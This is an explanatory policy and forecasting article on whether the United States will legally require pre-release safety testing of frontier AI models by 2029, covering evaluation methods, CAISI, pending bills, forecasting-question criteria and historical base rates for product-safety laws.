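# Will the United States require safety testing of AI models before release by 2029?

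## What a federal testing mandate would be, and where US policy stands

Pre-deployment safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it to users. The leading AI companies already do some of this voluntarily. A federal testing mandate would make it a legal duty and penalize developers that failed to comply, for example with a fine or an order to withdraw the model. Up to December 2026, the US government has relied instead on requests and promises, which companies can ignore or drop without penalty. Whether it moves to a mandate by 2029 depends on Congress, the president and the federal agencies, which each have a different legal route to one.

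The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers have not agreed on how to define them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that US bills often set a high threshold for the computing power used in training, sometimes along with one for the cost of that computing or the developer's revenue. Either way, a mandate would apply to a few very large developers and not to most of the firms that build products on their models.

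### What the tests consist of

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something its developer would prefer it could not. The Next Web reported that government evaluators check whether a model can help make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that people could find hard to control at scale. They often test a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A released model will normally refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, but users find ways around refusals, so the testers want to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

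One common test design measures "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from having the model. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The testers recruit 200 people without laboratory training and randomly assign 100 to use the internet and 100 to use both the internet and the model. Everyone spends the same number of days on the same laboratory task, which involves a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. Specialists grade the results without knowing who had the model. If 10 people in the internet group succeed and 25 in the group with the model do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The developer must then decide whether that is too much, and whether stronger safeguards would reduce it.

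The result depends heavily on choices that the testers make. Participants who have never used a chatbot will get less out of the model than practised users would, and a task that nobody can finish in the time allowed will show no uplift however capable the model is. A trial like this can also take months, so developers often fall back on something quicker, such as a bank of questions about laboratory problems that a computer can mark. A law that said only "test the model" would leave all of this open, and a developer could comply with a very weak test. Somebody has to write the standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has made a start with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which the public can comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies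 now use for AI.)

### Who runs them

Developers do much of the testing themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they would check their models for severe risks. Twenty companies had promised such policies at or after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Developers know their models best and have the earliest access to them, but they lose money when a test delays a launch.

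Third-party evaluation, by a body that is neither the developer nor the government, is one answer to that conflict of interest, but only a partial one while the developer picks and pays the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. A recent White House accord leaves the problem in place, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire the external safety auditors themselves, by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditing also differs somewhat from testing, since an auditor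 may check a company's claims and procedures without running any tests on the model.

The government's own tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older abbreviation is still in common use.

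CAISI has no power to compel companies to do anything. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

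The government can already test frontier models before release, at least when developers cooperate. CAISI's independence is less certain. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, disclosed that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A mandate that sent every frontier model to CAISI would give whoever directs CAISI real influence over product launches.

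### Four duties that are easy to confuse

News reports use "safety testing" for several legal duties with different effects. A duty to test requires the developer to run an evaluation before release, or to let someone else run one, but it need not give anyone the power to stop the release. OpenAI has asked for roughly this arrangement. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), the company proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but argued that regulators should not decide whether a developer may deploy them.

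A duty to report requires a developer to hand over the results of its tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed such a duty by requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) in its coverage of Trump's later order. Reporting and testing often go together, but a duty to report does not by itself require a company to run tests.

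Under a duty to publish a safety plan, a developer must write down how it will assess and reduce severe risks, then publish the document, usually with some parts removed. This duty is central to the frontier AI laws that several states have passed. The plan may well describe tests, but whether the developer must carry them out depends on the rest of the law, which headlines about a new "AI safety law" rarely make clear.

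The heaviest burden is having to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime of this kind. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block can release its model once it has met its other duties.

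Deadlines can similarly weaken a duty to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI did not finish in time. The paper concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It would still formally be a mandate, which is a reason to read a bill's text before forecasting its effects.

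### Statute, regulation and executive order

Federal law could impose any of these duties through three instruments. A statute is an act of Congress that the president has signed or that Congress has passed over a veto. It is the hardest of the three to make and to remove, since repeal takes another statute, though a court can strike down one that violates the Constitution. A statute's requirements can also take effect long after it is enacted. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if a president signed it in July 2028, they would not apply until January 2030.

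A regulation is a rule that a federal agency makes under a power Congress has given it by statute. Agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the main objections and issues a final rule. This commonly takes a year or more. A later administration that wants to undo the rule normally has to follow the same procedure and give reasons for the change. A court can also set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its power or reasoned badly, and Congress can use a fast procedure to cancel recent rules, subject to the president's veto.

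Many statutes need regulations before they work. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. "Frontier model" and "adequate test" could easily lack settled definitions for years after a testing law passed.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue one in a day, without Congress. An order mainly binds federal agencies, and it can put duties on private companies only under a power the president already has from the Constitution or a statute. The next president can cancel it with a signature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023 and Trump rescinded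 it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### How a bill becomes law

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end of it expires. The next Congress, the 120th, runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only about a month before the current Congress ends, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

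A new bill goes first to a committee, a small group of members who handle one subject, and most bills get no further. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Committee approval makes a bill ready for the full House, but the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote.

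The House passes bills by simple majority. The Senate does too, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block one. Neither party usually has 60 seats, so most laws need support from both. The main exception is a special procedure for budget bills, but a safety rule with little effect on the budget would be hard to pass this way.

Once both chambers pass the same text, the president can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). Sponsors who cannot pass a bill alone often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts almost every year, such as the defence bill. Members and presidents are reluctant to reject a whole defence bill over one provision they dislike.

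AI bills also tend to raise preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Many companies would like one national rule in place of several state ones, so supporters of a mandate can offer preemption in exchange for support. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, however, none of the three main frontier AI bills under consideration would have preempted stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues found. Leaving out preemption may please Democrats,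 but it also gives Republicans and AI companies one less reason to support a bill.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute, regulation or executive order generally requires AI developers to test their models before release. Developers submit models to CAISI under voluntary agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to certain models but does not require a licence. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues say that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. Companies may therefore feel more pressure to cooperate than the voluntary agreements suggest. Democrats take control of both chambers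 of Congress in January 2027, while Trump keeps the veto until his term ends on 20 January 2029.

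## Deciding what counts as a mandate, and by what date

Two forecasters can agree about everything Congress and the president will do before 2029 and still give very different probabilities that the United States will "require safety testing", because they may mean different things by the phrase. Forecasting sites therefore attach resolution criteria to each question, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is Yes or No. One reader commenting on an unrelated question in the blog Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest gave estimates from 80% down to 5%, depending on the criteria.

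In 2026, traders on Polymarket could buy contracts that paid a dollar if Trump ordered a federal review of AI model releases by 30 June. The rules, copied in Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026), covered any executive action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal process for reviewing new models before public release. They excluded non-binding statements but did not specify whether the review had to be mandatory for developers. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews. The price reached 94 cents that day and was 60 cents on 4 June. Little money was involved, so a few traders could move the price a long way. But the order was public by then, and much of the remaining doubt was about whether it met the criteria.

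### Four published questions

The closest published question is on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from many people. Its wording appears in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). The answer is Yes if a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" is "enacted, issued, or adopted" before 20 January 2029. The word "mandating" excludes voluntary schemes. "Safety checks" is less precise and could mean a laboratory trial with 200 participants or a form listing the risks the developer has considered.

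The Astral Codex Ten contest for 2026 included a question on whether the United States would adopt a new "AI safety requirement" during the year. Under the criteria in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a copy on a play-money betting site, the requirement must apply to a private entity that develops or deploys AI models, and its purpose must be to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or misuse. Safety evaluations would qualify, but so would incident reporting or limits on who can use a model. The question was still open after the voluntary order of June 2026. The Metaculus question of the same title listed "Watered down EO" among the factors that made a Yes less likely.

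The research organisation RAND also runs a forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* covered only statutes, and it resolved No at the end of 2025. To count, a bill had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as a safety or transparency standard, a prohibited use, or an enforced compliance system. A statute that banned one use of AI could therefore have produced a Yes without requiring any testing.

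The last of the four questions, also on Metaculus, has a much later deadline: whether, before 2035, the United States will require certain AI systems to be evaluated for global catastrophic risks by accredited bodies. Because the title specifies accredited bodies, the answer would presumably be No if Congress told developers to test their own models. If a law sent every model to CAISI, people would disagree about whether a government office is an "accredited body".

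| Subject of the question | Legal instruments | What the duty must be | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks | Law, regulation or executive order | "Safety checks" for AI models | Before 20 January 2029 |
| New AI safety requirement | Law or executive order | Any safety requirement based on a model's general capability | Before 1 January 2027 |
| Legislation regulating AI | Statute only | Any binding requirement or prohibition specific to AI | Before 1 January 2026 |
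| Evaluation by accredited bodies | Not stated in the title | Evaluation for global catastrophic risks by accredited bodies | Before 2035 |

A question's title can also suggest testing when its criteria do not include it. The Polymarket question in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* did not list testing among its qualifying provisions, which were bans on creating or releasing certain systems, limits on training, limits on use, and requirements for human oversight. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the contract terms of another real-money exchange, has a similar list and adds restrictions on Americans' use of foreign language models. Under Kalshi's terms, a law against using a Chinese chatbot would count, but a law requiring tests of every frontier model might not, unless it also banned the models that failed.

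Some questions, such as sandman's (2025) *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* on Metaculus, concern what developers do rather than what the law requires. A forecast on that question is poor evidence about a mandate, because every developer might pay for an outside evaluation without being legally required to, or one might break a law by releasing a model without an evaluation.

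### Six choices in the wording

#### Enacted or in force

A rule can be issued months before anyone has to obey it, and some rules never take effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a regulation that required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before it was due to take full effect (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, 2025). The answer would have been Yes if the question had been whether the government would issue such a rule, but No if it had been whether companies would ever have to comply in full.

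Question writers have handled this in several ways. RAND's question on export controls requires an effective date inside the window, but a control still counts if enforcement starts later. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is stricter and counts a law only once it applies. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, on large training runs, was much looser, since a formal commitment was enough even without implementation. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place* depended on the law as it stood on 31 December 2025, so a rule that the government made and then withdrew before that day would not have counted.

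Whether a law must be in force by January 2029 or only enacted by then is probably the most important of the six choices. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so the Act would have to become law by about 20 July 2027, less than seven months into the new Congress, for those provisions to be in force by 20 January 2029. If enactment is enough, its supporters have another year and a half.

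#### All developers or only the largest

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). Only a handful of companies are that large, but a law on them would cover most of the models that testing is meant for, so it makes sense to count it as a mandate.

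Another contest reader wondered whether a US requirement would reach Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. A law can avoid this problem by covering any model offered to users in the United States, wherever its developer is based, and a forecasting question can use the same test.

#### Testing or only reporting

The reporting duty in the question about 31 December 2025 applied to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government about their plans, who held the model weights and how those were protected, and the results of any red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A company that had done no red-teaming could comply by reporting that it had no results. The large developers all do some red-teaming, but under this duty alone they could legally have stopped.

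The same problem comes up with a federal law modeled on state laws. CSIS lists assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety plan as separate parts of the usual frontier AI law, and Congress could require the plan without the assessment.

Some questions require more than testing. The Manifold question on a law in force requires an evaluation that could in principle keep a model off the market. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) is stricter still. A testing mandate that let the developer release the model whatever the result would not meet the Metaculus question's conditions, and probably not the Manifold question's either.

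#### General-purpose models or any AI product

If any AI product counts, the United States already has a mandate. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-based medical devices before companies can sell them. To avoid this, the contest question covers only requirements based on a model's general capability and excludes those based on a particular application, audience or type of content.

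Forecasters can easily miss an exclusion like that. An automated trader on Manifold said it switched from No to Yes partly because a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. These requirements mostly concern who is using a chatbot, so the bill probably wouldn't have counted even if it had become law.

#### Statute alone, or also orders and rules

Counting executive orders can raise the probability a good deal because they are so quick to make. Question writers differ on which measures count. RAND's legislation question excluded executive orders and new agency regulations. The contest question includes orders but does not mention regulations. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) counts statutes and final regulations but not orders.

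To count as a mandate, an order must also itself put a duty on companies. Many executive orders only tell an agency to study a problem or draft a rule. RAND's export question excludes these by counting only orders that "directly impose" restrictions. Orders can also be short-lived, so the Manifold question on a law in force counts an order only if it survives for 100 days after the opposing party takes the White House. If Trump signed a testing order and a Democrat won in 2028, nobody could settle that question until 30 April 2029.

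RAND's criteria for a statute list only a president's signature and a veto override, but a bill also becomes law if the president does nothing for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session. A president who disliked a popular safety bill might well let it become law this way.

#### One company or a general rule

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models because it was concerned that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the models for all customers, according to the background to Manifold's question on Mythos-class models. The order was legally binding and affected models already in use, so it was in some ways more severe than a testing requirement. The criteria exclude it by name, along with other actions against individual companies.

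Excluding the directive seems right for a question about a mandate, because it required nothing of other developers before their next release. RAND's export question similarly requires a control that is not limited to one company. A Kalshi market from May 2026 would also have excluded the directive, because its rules required the president to sign the action and did not count actions by cabinet members, according to Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026).

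### Three readings of "by 2029"

Read literally, "by 2029" means before 1 January 2029. Metaculus uses "by" this way when it shortens "before 2028" to "by 2028" in the title of its veto question. In conversation, though, people often include the year they name, which here would add a year under another president.

A deadline of 1 January 2029 falls two days before the 120th Congress ends. Congress tends to finish its largest bills in December, and some slip into January. The defence bill for 2021, which contained a long section on AI research, became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate completed the override of Trump's veto. That was one day too late to count for a question about AI legislation "before 2021".

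Moving the deadline to 20 January 2029 adds 19 days and covers all of Trump's term. The extra days are useful because departing administrations often issue rules in their last weeks, as Biden's did with the export rule on model weights. This deadline also limits the forecast to one president, and forecasters can already study his views on testing.

If the deadline is the end of 2029, it falls more than 11 months into the term of a new president, since Trump cannot be elected again, and there will also be a newly elected Congress. The new president could sign an order on the first day, but a regulation would be much harder to finish in time, and a new bill would have to move unusually fast. The extra year therefore helps most with executive orders and with bills that were already close to passing. However, if only the law in force on 31 December 2029 counts, any order Trump signed in 2027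 might be excluded because the new president had cancelled it.

A later deadline can only raise the probability of an event that counts as soon as it happens. Moving the deadline from 1 to 20 January 2029 should add perhaps a percentage point or two. Moving it to the end of 2029 could add much more, depending largely on who wins the November 2028 election.

Prediction markets have already had trouble with dates. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a Polymarket question on a US bitcoin reserve stalled after Trump signed an order on the subject. It quoted a warning that orders and bills can take effect after the period a market covers. The first version of the Manifold question on a law in force had a smaller gap. Its writer found that a law taking effect on 31 December 2030 would have fitted none of the answers.

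### A strict and a broad definition

Most of these choices push the probability up or down, so it helps to put the demanding ones together and the generous ones together.

Under the strict definition, a federal statute or final regulation must be in force by the deadline. It must require developers of frontier models, as a class, to have each new model tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release, and there must be a penalty for developers that do not comply.

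Under the broad definition, a mandate is any federal statute, final regulation or executive order that places a new, binding safety duty on developers of general-purpose models. The duty could be testing, reporting, publishing a safety plan or undergoing an audit. The measure must be adopted by the deadline, but the duty may begin later.

Anything that meets the strict definition also meets the broad one, so the broad probability is never lower and can be much higher. In a made-up example, a forecaster sees a 30% chance of some binding safety duty by the deadline, and thinks half of such measures would require testing before release and a third of those would be statutes or regulations already in force. The same beliefs then give a probability of 30% under the broad definition and 5% under the strict one.

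Six cases show where the definitions part.

| Case | Strict | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report red-team results but need not do any red-teaming | No | Yes | Reporting is a safety duty, but it is not testing |
| The government may review a model for a fixed period if the developer agrees | No | No | The developer can refuse |
| A statute requires developers to publish a safety plan and nothing more | No | Yes | The developer decides whether the plan includes tests |
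| Developers must undergo independent audits after release | No | Yes | The audit comes after users have the model |
| Federal agencies may buy only models that have passed safety tests | No | No | The developer can give up the sales |
| A statute requires testing before release, but the agency has not written the rules by the deadline | No | Yes | Congress has created the duty, but it is not yet in force |

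The voluntary window is the easiest of these to judge because the June 2026 order does not require testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance system, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that it does not mandate tests. A question that tried to measure informal pressure on companies to cooperate would be very hard to settle.

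Disclosure laws can be harder to classify. Suppose a statute requires developers to publish safety plans and fines them for breaking those plans, and one developer's plan promises tests before every release. That developer has a legal duty to test, but it wrote the duty itself and may be able to rewrite it, while a competitor with a vaguer plan has no such duty. No is the better answer unless the statute requires every plan to include testing.

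A procurement condition could considerably affect a company with large government contracts, but it is still a term of sale, and the contest question also excludes it.

A statute whose rules are still unwritten is the case most likely to cause a dispute in January 2029. Such rules can take years to settle, and the key definition in the cyber-incident law of 2022 is still unsettled after four. Even a short timetable could run past the deadline. One Senate bill would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills. If the president signed such a bill on 1 December 2028, the programme would be due on 1 March 2029, under the next president.

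### A model question

A useful question falls between the two definitions. It should count only testing requirements, because reporting and disclosure laws are separate policies that are more likely to pass. It can also count a statute that orders an agency to write testing rules, even if the rules aren't finished by the deadline. Congress has already made the political decision at that point, and waiting for the rules would mostly measure how fast the agency works. A statute that merely allows an agency to require tests should not count, because a later official would still have to decide whether to require them.

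Under the wording below, the deadline is 20 January 2029. The first five cases in the table count as No. The sixth counts as Yes if the statute orders the agency to write the rules and sets a date for them.

The answer is Yes if, after 5 December 2026 and before 20 January 2029 (Washington time), the US federal government adopts a binding requirement for safety testing of AI models before release. The requirement must come from a statute, a final or interim final regulation, or an executive order that itself imposes the duty. A statute counts whether the president signs it, Congress overrides a veto, or it becomes law without a signature. Proposed rules, guidance, and orders to study or draft a rule do not count. The measure must require developers to test general-purpose AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to submit them for such tests, before releasing them to users in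 the United States. The developer, the government or a third party may run the tests, and nobody needs the power to block a release. A duty only to report results, publish a safety plan or undergo an audit after release does not count. A developer that fails to comply must face a fine, a ban on release or another legal penalty. Reviews that a developer may refuse do not count, and neither do conditions on sales to the government. The measure must apply to a class of models or developers, which may be small and which the government may define by a classified threshold. An order to one named company does not count, and neither does a requirement limited to one application, audience or type of content. The date of enactment, signature or publication in the Federal Register must fall within the period. The duty may begin later, and an agency may still have to write the testing rules, if the measure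 orders the agency to write them and sets a date no later than 31 December 2030 for the rules or the duty. A later repeal or court ruling does not change a Yes.

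## How often Congress passes laws of this kind

Forecasts of rare political events usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar, is difficult. A testing mandate could be compared with bills in general, AI bills, product-safety laws or laws aimed at technology companies, and Congress has treated those groups very differently.

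### The share of bills that become law

By 2 December 2026, members of the 119th Congress had introduced 17,500 bills, and 149 (about 0.9%) had become law, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). About 87% of the bills had not made it past committee, and another 2.4% had won committee approval but stalled before a vote of the full chamber.

The final share will be somewhat higher, because Congress finishes much of its work at the end of a term. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws in mid-October, so about 28 more passed in the next seven weeks. At the same stage the 118th Congress had passed 137 laws by USAFacts' count, and it finished with about 275, so roughly half of its laws came in the last month or two. A testing bill that seems stalled in November 2028 could still pass before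 the deadline.

LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* gives totals for earlier Congresses. These totals appear to include resolutions, many of which cannot become law, so the true shares of bills that became law are probably a little higher.

| Congress | Introduced | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–16) | 12,073 | 326 | 2.7% |
| 115th (2017–18) | 13,557 | 338 | 2.5% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
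| 117th (2021–22) | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |

The share roughly halved over the period, but mostly because members introduced 60% more measures. The number completed rose slightly until the 118th Congress.

### AI bills

Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress, according to VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, though the count depends on what qualifies as an AI bill. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counted every bill that used the term "artificial intelligence" and found hundreds since January 2017, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Even if only 25 of 900 such bills had passed, the success rate would be nearly 3%, which is no worse than for bills in general.

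But none of those laws required companies to safety-test AI models before release. Nearly half were provisions in defence or spending bills. The Congressional Research Service describes the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly coordinates federal research, as arguably the most expansive of them. As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law giving an agency broad power to regulate how companies develop or use AI.

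As of 3 August, law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law from the 119th Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. The tracker includes only selected bills, so it gives no total to compare with the previous Congress's 150. It also leaves out AI provisions in larger laws. For example, Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that the defence act for fiscal 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

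Congress is paying more attention to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Opponents of regulation have also struggled to pass their proposals. In July 2025, for example, the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a major budget bill.

### Why the rate per bill misleads

If members introduce 20 bills that would require safety tests and one passes, the success rate per bill is 5%, but the answer to the forecasting question is Yes. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast by multiplying the number of testing bills by 1% or 2%.

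Many bills were never likely to pass. Washington Monthly, a politics magazine, wrote of the 113th Congress that some bills are really press releases and others are partisan talking points. House and Senate members also often introduce the same bill separately, so it is counted twice. And a serious bill may fail in one Congress and pass in the next, so a single proposal that took three or four years is counted as one failure and one success.

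Most counts of the bills Congress enacts leave out those whose text became law as part of a larger bill. *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum that first appeared on the bill-tracking site GovTrack, included them and counted 196 bills enacted in 2025, compared with the usual figure of 61. The annual defence act alone contained 40 other bills and filled 1,259 of the year's 1,976 pages of new law. Political scientists call bills enacted this way "hitchhikers". *More Effective Than We Thought*, by Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, found that counting them makes Congress look more productive and less partisan.

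Laws have been getting longer for decades. Brookings (2024) reports an average of 2.5 pages per law in 1947–48 and 5.3 in 1973–74. The 2025 figures give an average of about 32 pages, although that count may use a different page size.

A bill's number may not show what the bill contains. In November 2026 the Senate replaced the text of a House bill, H.R. 2347, with its own. The House accepted the new version on 1 December, and the president signed it two days later, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). A testing mandate could become law the same way, under a number and title unrelated to AI. It therefore makes more sense to ask how often Congress acts on an issue than how often it passes a bill.

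### Safety laws that came before the sale

Congress has several times required companies to satisfy the government about a product before selling it. The best-known case began in the autumn of 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity because no law required it. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

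A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since June 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so the law was more like today's proposals to let the government block a model than like licensing.

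Congress created a licensing system for drugs in 1962. Companies had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill in April 1961, after spending more than two years investigating drug companies, mostly over prices. The bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide, which FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept off the US market, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The news revived the bill, and Congress passed a drug law within three months, but the law dropped most of what Kefauver had wanted on prices.

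Two more laws followed in 1976. One required FDA approval for the riskiest medical devices, after injuries and deaths among users of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. The other, the Toxic Substances Control Act, required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical. It did not generally require them to test the chemical first, so a similar law on AI would not count as requiring safety testing before release.

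| Law | First formal proposal | Event that helped it pass | Signed | Wait from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | June 1933 | Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | June 1938 | 5 years |
| Drug effectiveness | April 1961 | Thalidomide, summer 1962 | October 1962 | 1 year 6 months |
| Medical devices | September 1970 | Dalkon Shield, 1974 | May 1976 | 5 years 8 months |
| Toxic chemicals | February 1971 | Several pollution scandals | October 1976 | 5 years 8 months |

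Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced AI models in September 2023. Five years from then is September 2028, and five years and eight months is May 2029, just after the deadline. A mandate could still pass in time, but it would probably have to move about as fast as the earlier successes did.

Congress can pass laws of this kind because an industry wants them, as well as in response to disasters. In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department power to certify aircraft as airworthy, largely because the aviation industry wanted federal rules that would persuade the public to fly. OpenAI's request for mandatory federal testing is a recent parallel.

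Of the 50 Congresses since 1927, at least eight (16%) created or greatly strengthened a federal review of some class of products before sale. The laws covered drugs (1938 and 1962), pesticides (1947), food additives (1958), colour additives (1960), medical devices and chemicals (both 1976), new tobacco products (2009) and chemicals again (2016). Six of the eight Congresses sat before 1977, so the rate fell from 24% in the first half of the period to 8% in the second.

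These rates cover all products, and AI is only one, which is a reason to make the estimate for AI lower. But most Congresses had no prominent new product that was already the subject of several testing bills. The rate for such a product should be higher than average, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Disasters that led to nothing

The drug cases may overstate how often disasters lead to laws. People remember the elixir of 1937 partly because a law followed, and anyone who collects examples by starting from laws will miss the disasters that led to none. It is better to start from a list of disasters and count how many led to laws.

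Only one of the four deadliest US coal mine disasters since 2000 led to a new federal mine safety law, though four cases are a small sample. The disasters killed 13 people in Alabama in 2001, 12 at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006, 9 in Utah in 2007 and 29 at the Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, in 2010. Sago led to the new law, which President Bush signed within six months. After Upper Big Branch, a majority of the House voted for another mine safety bill in December 2010, but it failed because the vote took place under a procedure that required two-thirds.

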